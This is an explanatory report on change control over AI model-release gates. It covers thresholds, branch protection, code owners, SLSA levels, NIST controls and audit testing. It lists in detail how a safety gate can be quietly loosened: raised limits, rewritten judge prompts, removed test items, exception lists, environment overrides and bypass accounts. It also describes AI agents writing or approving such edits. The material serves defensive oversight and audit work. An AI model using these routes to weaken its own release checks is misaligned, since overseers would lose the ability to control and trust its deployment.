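# Change control over the code and thresholds of automated model-release gates

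## What a release gate is and how it can be loosened

Before releasing a model, AI developers usually run it on a fixed set of prompts or tasks and score the answers. A release gate is a program that compares each score with a numerical limit, called a threshold, and either blocks the release or allows it. In ordinary software, the gate may simply check that every test passes. With language models, the score is more often a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model helped with, so someone has to choose the rate at which the gate blocks a release.

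That choice is stored as a number in a file that engineers can edit. Change control is the set of rules and records for requesting, reviewing, approving, testing and deploying such edits. For a release gate, the central question is whether the company would catch an engineer's quiet loosening of a threshold in time, before the next release.

### From evaluation run to release decision

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate that controlled internal releases of a marketing-analytics assistant made up of eight language-model agents. Each time a developer merged a change into the main branch, the pipeline ran the new build on a set of test questions, recorded the answers and the steps behind them, and computed five metrics. The assistant had to complete at least 80% of tasks, keep context in at least 90% of multi-turn research tests, answer within 15 seconds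 in 95% of cases, pass at least 95% of safety tests, and cite evidence in at least 80% of the answers that needed it. The gate promoted a build that met all five targets, rejected one that fell below 70% of any target (below 56% for evidence, for example), and held anything in between for an engineer to review. In 38 runs over four weeks, it promoted 36 builds and rejected two, both because only half of the answers that needed evidence cited it.

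*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression tests for AI agents, defines a gate as a function with three outputs. The gate deploys the release if the test suite passes and coverage (how much of the agent's behavior the tests exercised) reaches a set minimum. It blocks the release if the suite fails, and sends it to a person if the verdict is inconclusive or coverage is below the minimum. The minimum is a setting, and lowering it would turn some manual reviews into automatic deployments without changing any test results.

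People can edit a gate in five places:

- the gate code, which reads the scores, makes the comparisons and returns the decision;
- the threshold file, which holds the limits;
- the evaluation list, which names the evaluations to run, their test items and their scoring rules (often the instructions for a second model, a "judge", that grades the answers);
- the pipeline definition, which tells the build system when to run the evaluations and what to do with the result;
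- the exception list, which names tests, models or findings that the gate should disregard.

The last four make up the gate configuration. Real systems do not always keep them separate. *Continuous evals in CI*, an Anthropic course page about testing a coding agent's instructions and settings, gives an example pipeline in which one file does several of these jobs. The file starts the test suite every night and whenever a pull request changes the agent's settings or the tests, counts the failures, and ends with a line that requires the count to be zero. That line is the threshold, although no file is called a threshold. The pipeline file is not among the paths that trigger the suite, so a pull request that edited only the threshold line would not start a run.

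Some settings are stored outside the code repository. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway to models from several vendors, where an administrator admits a new model through a series of data changes, without a code release. An activity log records every step. Rules that covered only the repository would not apply to these changes.

### A limit that moves from 2% to 5%

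Suppose a gate blocks any model that helps with more than 2% of harmful test requests, and the test contains 500 requests. A candidate model helps with 17 of them, or 3.4%, so the gate blocks it. An engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read line by line before anyone merges it. Most of the changes are routine, such as a renamed variable, a newer version of a library and tidier log messages, but the pull request also changes one line of the threshold file.

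```diff
- max_harmful_help_rate: 0.02
+ max_harmful_help_rate: 0.05
```

Once the change is in place, the same model with the same score passes.

| Candidate's score | Limit at 2% | Limit at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (5 of 500) | passes | passes |
| 3.4% (17 of 500) | blocked | passes |
| 6% (30 of 500) | blocked | blocked |

The edit changes the gate's decision only for scores above 2% and up to 5%. If the team is testing a model that scores 1%, it passes under either limit, so the result doesn't reveal the edit. The looser limit stays in the file, and when a later candidate scores in that range, the gate will report an ordinary pass.

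Maiorano recomputed all 38 decisions without the safety metric, and none changed, because every run had scored at least 96% against a minimum of 95%. A team that watched only the gate's decisions would have had no sign in four weeks that the safety check was gone. Leaving out the evidence metric, by contrast, would have promoted both bad builds.

### Other edits with the same effect

A reviewer who looks only for changes to the 2% will miss several edits that let the 3.4% candidate through just as well.

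Changing the scoring rule is one way to loosen a gate. If 9 of the 17 bad answers gave full instructions and 8 gave partial ones, counting only the full ones lowers the score to 1.8% and the model passes. Rewriting the judge's instructions can have the same effect but is harder to notice, because the metric keeps its name.

Removing test items also loosens a gate. If 10 of the 17 failures fall in one category of 100 requests and that category is removed, the candidate has 7 failures in 400, or 1.75%. Even a random cut makes a weak model more likely to pass, because small samples are noisy. A model whose true rate of harmful help is 3.4% would meet the 2% limit about one time in twenty on a random set of 500 requests, and nearly half the time on a set of 50. Maiorano's two shortest runs, with 13 tests each, scored 100% on safety, while the other 36 runs scored between 96% and 98%. Two runs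 are weak evidence, and the short suite may have had easier questions, but an auditor would want to see the number of test items next to every score.

Evaluations also crash, time out or return nothing, so the gate code has to handle missing results. Careful designs treat a missing result as a reason to stop. *AgentAssay* sends an inconclusive result to a person. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes gates that can block a model when required evidence is missing or cannot be verified. Changing one default in the code is enough to make a missing result count as a pass.

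A gate can also be loosened through its exception list. An entry that makes the gate skip one category of requests has the same effect on the result as deleting that category from the test set, but the test set still looks complete. Exceptions are normal in working systems, and it is useful to record who accepted each one, why, and when it expires.

*SAGE* (2026), a design for controlling high-impact generative models, is meant to close most of these routes. Its release record ties together the model's identity, the thresholds, the accepted risks, the open findings, the evaluator versions and an expiry date. Separate security and safety approvers sign the whole record. Any failed check keeps the model offline, and a material change cancels the admission until the developer re-evaluates the model and collects new signatures. In the running example, the move to 5% would need new signatures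 from two people outside the pull request, though this would not guarantee that they examined the number closely before signing.

### Why some threshold changes are legitimate

Thresholds have to stay editable, even though a ban on edits would be simpler, because a threshold is meaningful only for a particular test, and tests change. Anthropic advises teams to keep updating their evaluations, since better models stop failing the old cases and new cases have to replace them. Maiorano's question bank grew from 59 to 133 items in a month, and the task success rate gradually fell as it grew, which Maiorano attributes to harder questions. The 80% limit remained usable because it had been set 12 to 15 points below the usual score. A tighter limit might have started to block good builds.

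Suppose the team with the 2% limit replaces its 500 requests with a harder set. It runs several older models on both sets and finds that models which scored about 2% on the old set score about 5% on the new one. Moving the limit to 5% now keeps the gate roughly as strict as before. The changed line in the pull request is identical to the one that let the bad candidate through, but the reason for the change and the evidence for it are different.

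Faulty tests produce the same ambiguity. If 12 of the 500 requests turn out to be harmless and the candidate helped with 9 of them, deleting the 12 lowers its score to 8 in 488, or 1.6%. The deletion is a correction, but in the list of changes it looks like someone removed items that the model failed. Some limits also start as guesses. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* tell developers to set thresholds where they can, such as at least 85% of explanations being technically correct, but accept that for some metrics the team needs user feedback before it can know the right limit.

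Change control therefore requires judging the reasons for a change, which software does poorly. *Eval Gate Operations*, an internal guide from the shopping-rewards company Fetch Rewards, requires an author who makes a major change to a judge's scoring to tick a box in the pull request, confirming that the thresholds have a new baseline or that a follow-up task exists to set one. The company considered an automatic detector but decided against it for now, because it would either flag harmless rewording or miss a small edit that greatly changes the meaning. That description of the problem seems right to me, but a ticked box is only the author's word until a second person can open the old and new scores and check them.

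### Framework thresholds and the numbers in code

The word "threshold" can also refer to a level of capability or risk at which a company promises to act. Many AI companies name such levels in published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes them as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Companies usually state these framework thresholds in words.

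OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the two kinds connect. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A program can't compare a score with that definition, so OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached the level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

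For a dangerous capability, loosening a gate means raising the score that triggers concern. An engineer could do this without changing the published framework, and the panel could then receive a report with no warning in it. The panel would still see the results, so an alert member might object, but this depends on someone remembering the old limit. The framework itself may also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it.

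Companies occasionally publish a numerical threshold. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes one from xAI's 2025 framework, an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries. The post calls such limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety, but a published threshold gives outsiders something to compare with the one in the code. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) instead calls for an assessment of whether each risk is acceptable with a margin of security, and bases the final decision on an overall judgment. A threshold in the code could change a lot without plainly contradicting that wording.

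### Basic terms for controls

A preventive control stops a bad change from taking effect, while a detective control finds it afterwards. In the running example, a rule that a second person must approve any edit to the threshold file before it is merged is preventive, and repository platforms can enforce such a rule. A weekly comparison between the limits in use and the last approved limits is detective, and it helps only if it runs and somebody reads the result before the next release. The gate is itself a preventive control over models, and change control applies to the gate.

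For either type, auditors separately assess design effectiveness (whether the control would work if everyone followed it) and operating effectiveness (whether people did follow it throughout the period under audit). A rule that requires approval for changes to the threshold file but not the evaluation list has a design flaw, since someone could still loosen the gate by removing 100 test items. If the rule covers both files but an administrator skipped it three times in March, that is an operating failure. These terms come from audits of companies' financial controls. The main US standard for those audits is *AS 2201*, issued by the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees auditors of public companies.

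The usual evidence for a change is a pull request with its approvals and a change ticket, which is kept outside the code and records the reason for the change and who agreed to it. For the move from 2% to 5%, the pull request would show the new number, and the ticket should show the reason.

### Who owns the thresholds

At Fetch Rewards, a central platform team owns the judge rules, the conventions for thresholds and the gate's programming interface. Each product team owns its own data and decides which judges apply to each category of test. So the people who want a product released do not own the limits, but they help decide which evaluations count. An auditor would need to track changes to both the limits and the choice of evaluations.

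To undo a bad threshold change, an engineer at the company reverts the edit in the repository, copies the restored configuration to the evaluation system and refreshes a cache. According to the company's guide, this restores the old behavior within 15 minutes, with no new build or deployment. A loosened limit can take effect the same way, and it would not appear in a list of deployments. Fallback thresholds are in a different file, and changing them requires a restart, so there are two places to check.

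GitLab divides the work differently when it assesses models for its own products. A validation team handles the technical checks, and feature teams build the datasets for their features. Together they write the evaluation criteria, review the results and make the decision. This brings in people who know what the feature needs, but it also gives a team that is waiting for a model some influence over the standard the model must meet. Anthropic's course page goes further and has the team that owns a configuration change approve it. The engineer who moved the limit to 5% could then get approval from a teammate with the same deadline, unless a separate rule brought in somebody else.

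## What protected branches, code owners and two-person review enforce

A company can first stop the change from 2% to 5% on the platform that stores the threshold file. GitHub is one of the most widely used platforms and documents its settings publicly. Other platforms offer similar settings under other names. An administrator of a GitHub repository can protect the main branch, from which the company runs its gate, by setting conditions that every change must meet. Without this protection, anyone with write permission can put the new limit directly on the main branch before a colleague has seen it.

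### Pull requests and approvals

The simplest condition in GitHub's *About protected branches* is that every change must arrive through a pull request. The engineer then can't change the limit without leaving a pull request that shows the old and new numbers. But nobody has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, which covers a newer form of the same protection. The engineer could open and merge it alone within a minute.

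An administrator can require a number of approvals before a pull request can be merged. Only approvals from people with write permission count, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so even one required approval must come from a colleague, who can be anyone with write permission. A reviewer who objects to the new limit can block the merge by requesting changes. If that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection, unless the administrator has restricted dismissals to named people.

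Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose a colleague approves the pull request on Monday, when it contains only the renamed variable and the newer library, and the engineer adds the threshold line on Tuesday. Under the basic setting, Monday's approval still counts. If the administrator turns on dismissal of stale approvals, GitHub records the diff that the reviewer approved and cancels the approval when the diff changes. The drawback is repeated reviewing, because another team's merge can also change the diff and cancel a sound approval.

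A related setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest push (the last upload of changes) to approve it. This stops a colleague from adding the threshold line to somebody else's pull request and then approving the result. Older approvals stay valid, so on a branch that requires two approvals, one may still date from Monday. GitHub describes this setting as a compromise for complex pull requests and considers dismissing older approvals safer for teams worried about people slipping new content into an approved pull request.

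### Code owners

All of these settings count approvals without saying who must give them. Code owners fill that gap. A file called CODEOWNERS assigns people or teams to parts of the repository, and the administrator can require an owner's approval for any change to those parts. For the gate, the file might look like this:

```
*            @acme/engineering
/gate/       @acme/release-safety
/evals/      @acme/release-safety
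/.github/    @acme/release-safety
```

The first line makes the engineering team the default owner. The other lines assign the gate code and its thresholds, the evaluations, and GitHub's configuration directory to a release-safety team. A pull request that changes the threshold file needs that team's approval, even if the threshold change is only one line out of forty.

Someone skimming the CODEOWNERS file could easily believe that the safety team owns the thresholds when it doesn't. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the last line that matches a file decides its owner. If someone adds `*.yaml @acme/platform` at the bottom, a YAML threshold file passes to the platform team, even though the `/gate/` line naming the safety team is still there. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax, assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write permission, and ignores the whole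 file if it exceeds 3 MB.

When a line names two owners, approval from either one is enough. A company that wants approval from both can use GitHub's newer required reviewer rule (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). The rule covers up to 15 teams. For each team, the administrator chooses which files it must review and how many of its members must approve, from zero to ten. Zero adds the team for visibility only, so an auditor who finds the safety team in the rule must also check how many approvals it requires. The rule also accepts patterns that exclude files, and an exclusion placed after the gate directory could remove the threshold file from required review.

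### Other files that need the same protection

Anyone with write permission can edit the CODEOWNERS file. GitHub applies the version on the branch that will receive the change, so an edit to the ownership lines takes effect only after the pull request containing it is merged. If that edit needs only an ordinary approval, the threshold file is in practice no better protected, because someone can remove its owner in one pull request and change the thresholds in the next. GitHub therefore recommends assigning an owner to CODEOWNERS itself or to the whole `.github` directory.

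That directory also holds the pipeline definitions for GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service. A required check, such as the gate tests, must report "successful", "skipped" or "neutral" before anyone can merge. If an edit to the pipeline definition narrows the conditions under which the tests run, the check may report "skipped", which allows the merge. Any person or integration with write permission can also set a check's result, unless the administrator has named one app as its only accepted source.

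Required checks can also miss a conflict between two changes. Suppose one pull request replaces the 500 harmful requests with a harder set, and another adjusts the limit based on the old set. Each passes its own tests. Under the "strict" setting, the second branch must include the first change and rerun its checks before it merges. Under the "loose" setting, it can merge as it is, leaving the gate with a limit that nobody calibrated for the new set.

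For a threshold edit, the most useful required check is probably a test of the gate. The test feeds the gate invented scores of 1%, 3% and 6% and compares its decisions with the stored expected decisions of pass, block and block. After an engineer raises the threshold to 5%, the 3% score passes and the check fails. To merge the edit, the engineer would also have to change the expected decision for 3% from "block" to "pass", which is much plainer to a reviewer than the new threshold. Real scores can't reliably reveal the change because every candidate may score well enough to pass under either threshold, as in Maiorano's runs. The check adds little unless the expected decisions have the same owner as the thresholds.

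### Branch settings, administrators and bypass permissions

Branch settings are stored outside the repository's files, so changes to them don't go through a pull request. According to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*, people with administrator permission, or with a custom role that includes the right to edit repository rules, can change or delete them. Only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time, and a rule that names the branch exactly takes priority over one with a wildcard. A strict rule for all branches therefore has no effect on `main` if there is a weaker rule for `main` alone.

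Rulesets, the newer form, avoid this problem because several can apply to the same branch at once. Anyone who can read the repository can see the active rulesets, so an engineer on another team can check them without special access.

By default, ordinary branch protection does not bind administrators or people with bypass permission. An administrator who wanted the 5% limit could merge it without approval. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" extends the rules to them. GitHub also lets companies grant bypass permission through a custom role, without an administrator's other powers. Fewer people then need to be administrators, but the people who can skip a review are now listed in two places.

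Administrators who are bound by the rules can still edit them. One of them could turn off a requirement, merge a change and turn the requirement back on. A company can make this harder by defining the ruleset for the whole organization, because GitHub then blocks edits from the repository's settings. The administrators of the gate's repository would then need help from someone who can edit the organization's settings. There will always be someone with that access, however, and the company has to rely on detective controls for that person.

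GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a separate event for each time an administrator overrides a branch protection requirement, with fields for the person, the branch, the reasons, and the state before and after. Other events cover edits to the protection itself, such as changing whether it applies to administrators or adding a person to a ruleset's bypass list. On some plans, administrators can also see who changed a ruleset, when, and what changed, although GitHub's *Need to roll back a change to a ruleset?* (2023) notes that this history contains nothing from before the feature's public beta.

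Some bypasses are accidents. People with bypass permission used to push changes without being told that they had skipped a rule. GitHub now shows them a list of the skipped rules after the push, as announced in *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git*. In August, GitHub (2026) released a dashboard for managers and auditors that charts bypasses over time, ranks the people who use them most, and exports the figures for record keeping.

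A dashboard that shows no bypasses doesn't establish that every change followed the rules. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced exemptions, meant for trusted automation such as migration tools. A standard bypass requires a deliberate action and produces prominent audit signals, whereas an exemption silently skips the rules. If an exempt account moved the limit to 5%, the edit would still be in the file's history, but nothing would mark it as an exception. Anyone relying on the dashboard therefore also has to check the type of each entry on the bypass list and the status of each ruleset. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, a ruleset in "Evaluate" mode records which actions would have failed but doesn't stop them.

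### Thresholds stored outside the repository

These protections apply only to files in a repository, and many systems keep limits elsewhere. A database or a feature flag (a remote switch that alters how a running program behaves) lets a team change a limit without a new release. An environment variable, a value set outside the program and read when it starts, lets one program run with different settings in testing and production. If the gate reads its limit from any of these, someone can change it from 2% to 5% without opening a pull request or notifying the code owners.

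Mixed arrangements are harder to spot. The repository may hold a well-protected file with a limit of 2%, but the gate uses an environment variable instead if one is set. An auditor who checked only the file would find every approval in order and miss the override.

When someone updates a variable that GitHub stores for automated pipelines, the audit log records the person, the time and the variable's name, but GitHub's reference lists no field for the old or new value. If someone raised `MAX_HARMFUL_HELP_RATE` from 0.02 to 0.05, the log would show who changed it and when, but not either number. By contrast, the event for a change to a billing budget has fields for both the old and new amounts.

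The simplest remedy is for the gate to read its thresholds only from a file in an approved version of the repository, and to stop if a value from elsewhere would override one. If a team needs to keep thresholds in a database, the database needs its own approval step and history of values, because an activity log alone doesn't require anyone to approve a change beforehand.

### SLSA's four levels

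The evidence so far comes from one company's settings on one platform. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for protecting software against tampering, defines general levels of protection that a company can claim and others can check. Version 1.2 has a Source Track, which covers how people change source code. SLSA's *Source* requirements define four levels, each including the ones below it.

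At level 1, the company keeps its source in a version control system, and every revision has a fixed identifier. Someone who compares two revisions can see that the limit was 2% in one and 5% in the other.

Level 2 also requires the company to retain the branch's history and prevent anyone from rewriting it, so an engineer can't make 5% look like the original limit. For each new revision, the platform issues source provenance, a tamper-resistant statement made at the time of the change. It records who made the change, when, and which controls the platform enforced. GitHub's protected branches meet part of the Level 2 requirement by default because they block force pushes, which can replace a branch's history.

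At SLSA level 3, the platform must continuously enforce the company's own rules for the branch and record them in the provenance. One such rule could be that the release-safety team approves every change under `/gate/`. SLSA doesn't choose the rules, so a level 3 claim means little unless the reader knows them.

Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change before it reaches a protected branch. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. Their agreement must cover the final version, including edits made during the review. A GitHub branch that required one approval would fall short if that approval still counted after someone changed a threshold in a later edit.

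Reviewers must also be able to see clearly what a change does. The platform has to show line-by-line differences for plain text, but SLSA only recommends something equivalent for other formats. This weakens review of release gates because teams may store test sets as compressed data. If an engineer removes 100 of the 500 requests from such a file, the reviewer may see only that the file has changed. SLSA's *Source* page of example controls describes a stricter option that requires giving reviewers a full and meaningful comparison of the contents. The page's other options include approval by a named group of experts for each part of the code, and a record of the discussion that nobody can edit after the merge. The expert rule would be valuable for release gates because any two trusted persons can satisfy level 4, whether or not they understand evaluations.

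### What happens when a control lapses

SLSA treats a control as effective only while it is continuously in force, and each claim about a control has a start revision. If an administrator switches on two-person review when the main branch is at revision A, the review first protects the next revision, B. If the control later lapses, the company has to establish continuity again from a new revision and cannot claim the control for earlier revisions.

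Suppose the company has required two-person review since January. In June, an administrator turns it off for ten minutes to fix an urgent problem, and someone changes the gate's limit to 5% during that time. The company's claim of continuous two-person review since January ends there. A new claim can start with the first revision after the administrator restores the control, but the file already contains the 5% limit, and later reviewers have no reason to mention it.

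SLSA lists how long controls have run without a break as a possible future addition to its summary statements. For now, someone who reads only that a revision meets a level might not learn whether the controls have run for two years or a few days. To find a limit that someone set during a gap in the controls, a company has to compare the gate configuration from before and after the gap and review the differences as if they were new.

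### When an AI agent writes or approves the change

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. The requirement that this person be human had little practical effect when software agents mostly updated library versions, but it now determines whether many ordinary pull requests count as reviewed by two people.

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can write and review pull requests. By default, its reviews are comments and do not count as approvals. Since September, an administrator has been able to make Copilot's approval count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), which describes a public preview. New commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's, and a repository administrator can restrict the option to certain file paths. If the company turned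 it on for the whole repository and required one approval, an engineer could move the limit to 5% with no other human involved.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when a person asks Copilot for a pull request and then approves it, that approval doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve it. Without this rule, an engineer could have Copilot write a threshold edit and then approve it as the independent reviewer.

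| Who wrote the change | Who approved it | Do two trusted persons agree, under SLSA? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | A colleague | Yes |
| An engineer | An AI reviewer | No, only one |
| An AI agent | The engineer who asked for it | No, only one |
| An AI agent, at an engineer's request | A colleague | Only if the engineer counts as the uploader |
| An AI agent | Two engineers | Yes |

GitHub's rule allows the case in the fourth row when only one approval is required. Two people took part, but the engineer who asked for the change may never have read the result. Requiring two human approvals for agent-written changes to the gate would ensure that two people review the result, and it would add little work because threshold edits should be rare.

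SLSA lets a company give a "trusted robot" a standing exception, so that it can merge changes without two-person review. The examples are Dependabot, which updates libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. The definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent might meet that wording, because an engineer who gives it a task doesn't change its code. But the engineer does determine much of what it writes, which seems to defeat the purpose of the condition. Even a conventional robot can affect a gate's results, since a new version of a scoring library can change every score without changing a threshold. It would be safer to exclude the gate's directories from any such exception.

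Agents can also affect the pipeline. By default, GitHub requires a person's approval before it runs automated workflows on Copilot's changes, and it advises reviewers to check edits to the workflow files especially closely. A setting announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) lets administrators skip this approval for speed, but GitHub warns that workflows may have access to passwords and repository permissions. The default looks like the better choice for a repository that contains a release gate.

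In GitHub's audit log, the events for opening a pull request and for submitting a review each have a field that marks the actor as an agent. A company can use these fields to list every change to the gate that an agent wrote or approved, and then count how many people were involved in each.

### What NIST requires for configuration changes

SLSA covers source code, so a threshold in a database is outside its scope. The US standards agency NIST publishes a broader catalog of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, revision 5), which applies to a system's configuration wherever the organization stores it.

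Control CM-3, on configuration change control, requires an organization to decide which types of change need formal control, review each proposed change with explicit attention to its security and privacy impact, and document the decision. The organization must then implement the approved changes, keep the records for a set period, monitor change activity, and name a body, such as a change board, to oversee the process. If its list of controlled changes includes "release-gate thresholds", editing a threshold in a database requires the same review as editing one in a file, but if the list includes only "application code", the database edit may need no review.

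CM-5 requires the organization to define, document, approve and enforce physical and logical restrictions on who can make changes. An optional enhancement, CM-5(4), adds dual authorization, under which two qualified people must approve and implement any change to the components and information the organization selects. NIST expects both people to have the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organization approved, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely.

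Dual authorization, NIST's CM-5(4), would be stricter than an ordinary GitHub approval for changing the limit from 2% to 5%. It could cover the limit wherever the company stores it, and the second person would have to be competent to judge the number. But none of NIST's three standard baselines (low, moderate and high) includes CM-5(4), so a company could meet even the high baseline and still let one authorized person change the limit in a database.

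### Comparing the thresholds in force with an approved register

Because each preventive control has some exception, a company also needs a way to detect changes to thresholds. Another enhancement in the NIST catalog, CM-3(7), requires periodic reviews of a system to find unauthorized changes. For a release gate, reviewers can simply compare the current thresholds with a register of approved ones that the company keeps separate from the gate.

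Each entry in the register holds the limit's name and value, the version of the test it belongs to, the people who approved it, and the change ticket. When the gate runs, it writes the limits it applied into the release record, together with a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. The gate should compute the hash from the values in its memory, after applying any overrides from a database or environment variable. If it hashed the file instead, the hash would not change when an override replaced the file's 2% limit with 5%.

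A scheduled job then hashes the limits in force and compares the result with the hash of the approved entries. Both hashes must use the same entry order and number format, or writing 0.05 as 0.050 will set off a false alarm. The record also needs the values themselves, because a mismatch doesn't show what differs. The hash should cover the rest of the gate configuration too, or the removal of test items would go unnoticed.

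The scheduled job and the release record catch different things. Suppose the job runs every Sunday and the register holds a limit of 2%.

| What happened during the week | Sunday's job | Release record |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: limit moved to 5% without approval. Friday: release. | Finds a mismatch, two days late | Doesn't match the register |
| Tuesday: limit moved to 5%. Wednesday: release. Thursday: limit back to 2%. | Finds nothing | Doesn't match the register |
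| Tuesday: limit moved to 5%. No release yet. | Finds a mismatch in time | No record yet |
| Tuesday: two people approved 5% and updated the register. | Finds nothing | Matches the register |

A weekly job is too slow for a company that releases models every few days. The company can run the same comparison just before each release and block the release if the hashes differ, which turns a detective control into a preventive one. *SAGE*, which uses a signed record of the approved thresholds, works on a similar principle. The scheduled job is still useful because it can find a loosened limit before a release is due, while there is time to investigate the change.

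An engineer who can edit both the thresholds and the register can change them together, and the hashes will still match. The register and the comparison job therefore need a different owner from the gate. The job should also report when it finds no mismatch, because otherwise no report could mean either that it found nothing wrong or that it had stopped running.

The last row of the table is the hardest case. If a reviewer approved the 5% limit without noticing it, and the register took its new value from that approval, every later comparison with the register will show 5% as the correct limit.

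## How auditors test change control over a gate

If a loosened limit has entered the approved register, someone has to find out how it got there. Financial auditors do this routinely, and most of their method also works for release gates, though one of their main shortcuts does not.

### Relying on an earlier test

The PCAOB's AS 2201 lets auditors use benchmarking for fully automated controls, because a program makes the same comparison every time, while a person checking invoices by hand may skip one on a busy day. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline and may rely on it in later years without repeating the test. To do so, the auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed, and must keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations and find them effective. AS 2201 doesn't bind anyone who releases a model, but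 the same reasoning applies to an automated release gate.

Suppose an auditor tests a release gate with a 2% limit by feeding it scores of 1%, 3% and 6%. It passes the first and blocks the other two. A year later, the auditor compares the gate's program with last year's copy, finds them identical and relies on the old test results. But if the limit is stored in a separate file and someone has raised it to 5%, the same program now passes a score of 3%.

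The PCAOB warns that an automated control may depend on files, tables, data and parameters outside the program. The standard's example is a program that calculates interest income from a rate table. If someone enters a wrong rate, the program will calculate the wrong income even though its code hasn't changed. A release gate depends on its threshold file in the same way, so the baseline has to include the whole gate configuration.

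Benchmarking works best when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the program rarely changes, and a reliable report shows when the company last compiled it. Compilation dates are poor evidence for a gate, because someone can edit a threshold file without recompiling the program. A hash of both the code and the configuration would be better evidence.

Benchmarking is harder to apply to a gate that changes often. The PCAOB considers it especially effective for purchased software whose vendor gives customers no access to the source code, and a release gate is close to the opposite case. If the team edits the configuration before every release, the auditor can never verify that the control is unchanged, so last year's test is weak evidence about this year's gate. However, the code that compares a score with a limit may stay the same for years. An auditor could keep a baseline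 for that code and retest the configuration for each release.

A gate can stop working even if nobody changes it. The PCAOB gives the example of a control whose designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. The control fails once negative amounts appear. Similarly, a gate might receive scores as percentages and store its 2% limit as 2. If an updated evaluation starts to report 3.4% as 0.034, every model passes. Auditors therefore have to set a new baseline from time to time, and sooner if errors would have serious consequences.

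### Criteria for change control

Benchmarking assumes that change control works, which is what the auditor of a release gate is trying to find out. Auditors of US federal agencies test change control using the Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual (FISCAM), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The June 2026 edition, which includes GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire*, describes the problem as a control dependency, meaning that if people can configure a control, its effectiveness depends on who has access to the settings and how the company manages changes to them. The auditor has to test the control, the access and the change management before reaching a conclusion about any of them.

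Auditors using FISCAM also check whether the company has identified everything that needs change control. FISCAM's examples include source code, the running version of a program, and test fixtures (the fixed data and conditions a test uses). For a gate, these items would include the 500 harmful requests as well as the 2% limit.

Private companies more often refer to SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. Under criterion CC8.1, published by the American Institute of CPAs, a company should authorize, document, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. That is broad enough to include a threshold in a file or a database. But the company describes the system that the report covers and writes the controls that the auditor tests, so a report on the customer-facing service could leave out the internal pipeline that gates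 model releases.

Readers should therefore check the system description and the report type before taking a SOC 2 report as evidence about a gate. A type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that AI developers publish certifications of this kind, but say they found little evidence that outside assurance extends to company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

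### Following one change and checking the settings

An audit of the gate can begin with a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one real change from start to finish. The auditor should choose the change, because the team would offer its tidiest example. For the legitimate change from 2% to 5% after a team adopted a harder test, the auditor reads the change ticket, looks for the older models' scores on both tests, opens the pull request, identifies the approver, and finds the merged revision. Finally, the auditor checks the release record, which should show that the gate applied 2% before that revision and 5% from that revision onward.

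The auditor also asks the people involved what they did, but GAO doesn't accept interviews alone as sufficient evidence. Written procedures only describe how the control should work, so the auditor needs other evidence that people have put it into practice.

The auditor next checks the branch settings. A screenshot of today's settings is weak evidence of what they were last March. GAO makes the same point about watching people work, which is reliable evidence for the time when the auditor is present but shows nothing about any other time. The auditor therefore needs the history of the settings for the whole audit period, including changes to the list of people with bypass permission. If the platform deletes old log entries before the audit, the company must have exported them, or the auditor can't rule out that the rules were briefly turned off.

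### Building the complete list of changes

To judge a year of changes, an auditor needs the population, which is the complete list of changes made that year. Companies often offer an export from their ticket system, but it leaves out any change made without a ticket, and those are the changes the audit most needs to find. An auditor who samples from the export could find a ticket for every item and still learn nothing about the changes that had none.

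The repository's history is a better starting point. Suppose an auditor compares three lists of changes to the gate's files over a year:

| Source of the list | Changes found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change tickets | 9 | Three changes without a ticket |
| Merged pull requests | 11 | One change that an administrator made directly |
| History of the main branch | 12 | Changes to settings outside the repository |

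Even the longest list of changes can be incomplete. The auditor has to add changes to any limits stored outside the repository, using the logs of the systems that hold them. The search must also cover every relevant file, including the evaluation list, the exception list and the file that assigns code owners. If a team renamed the threshold file in May, for example, a search for its current name can miss the earlier history. GAO tells auditors to check the parameters of any extract that management provides, because a wrong date range or file path can omit items without leaving a visible gap.

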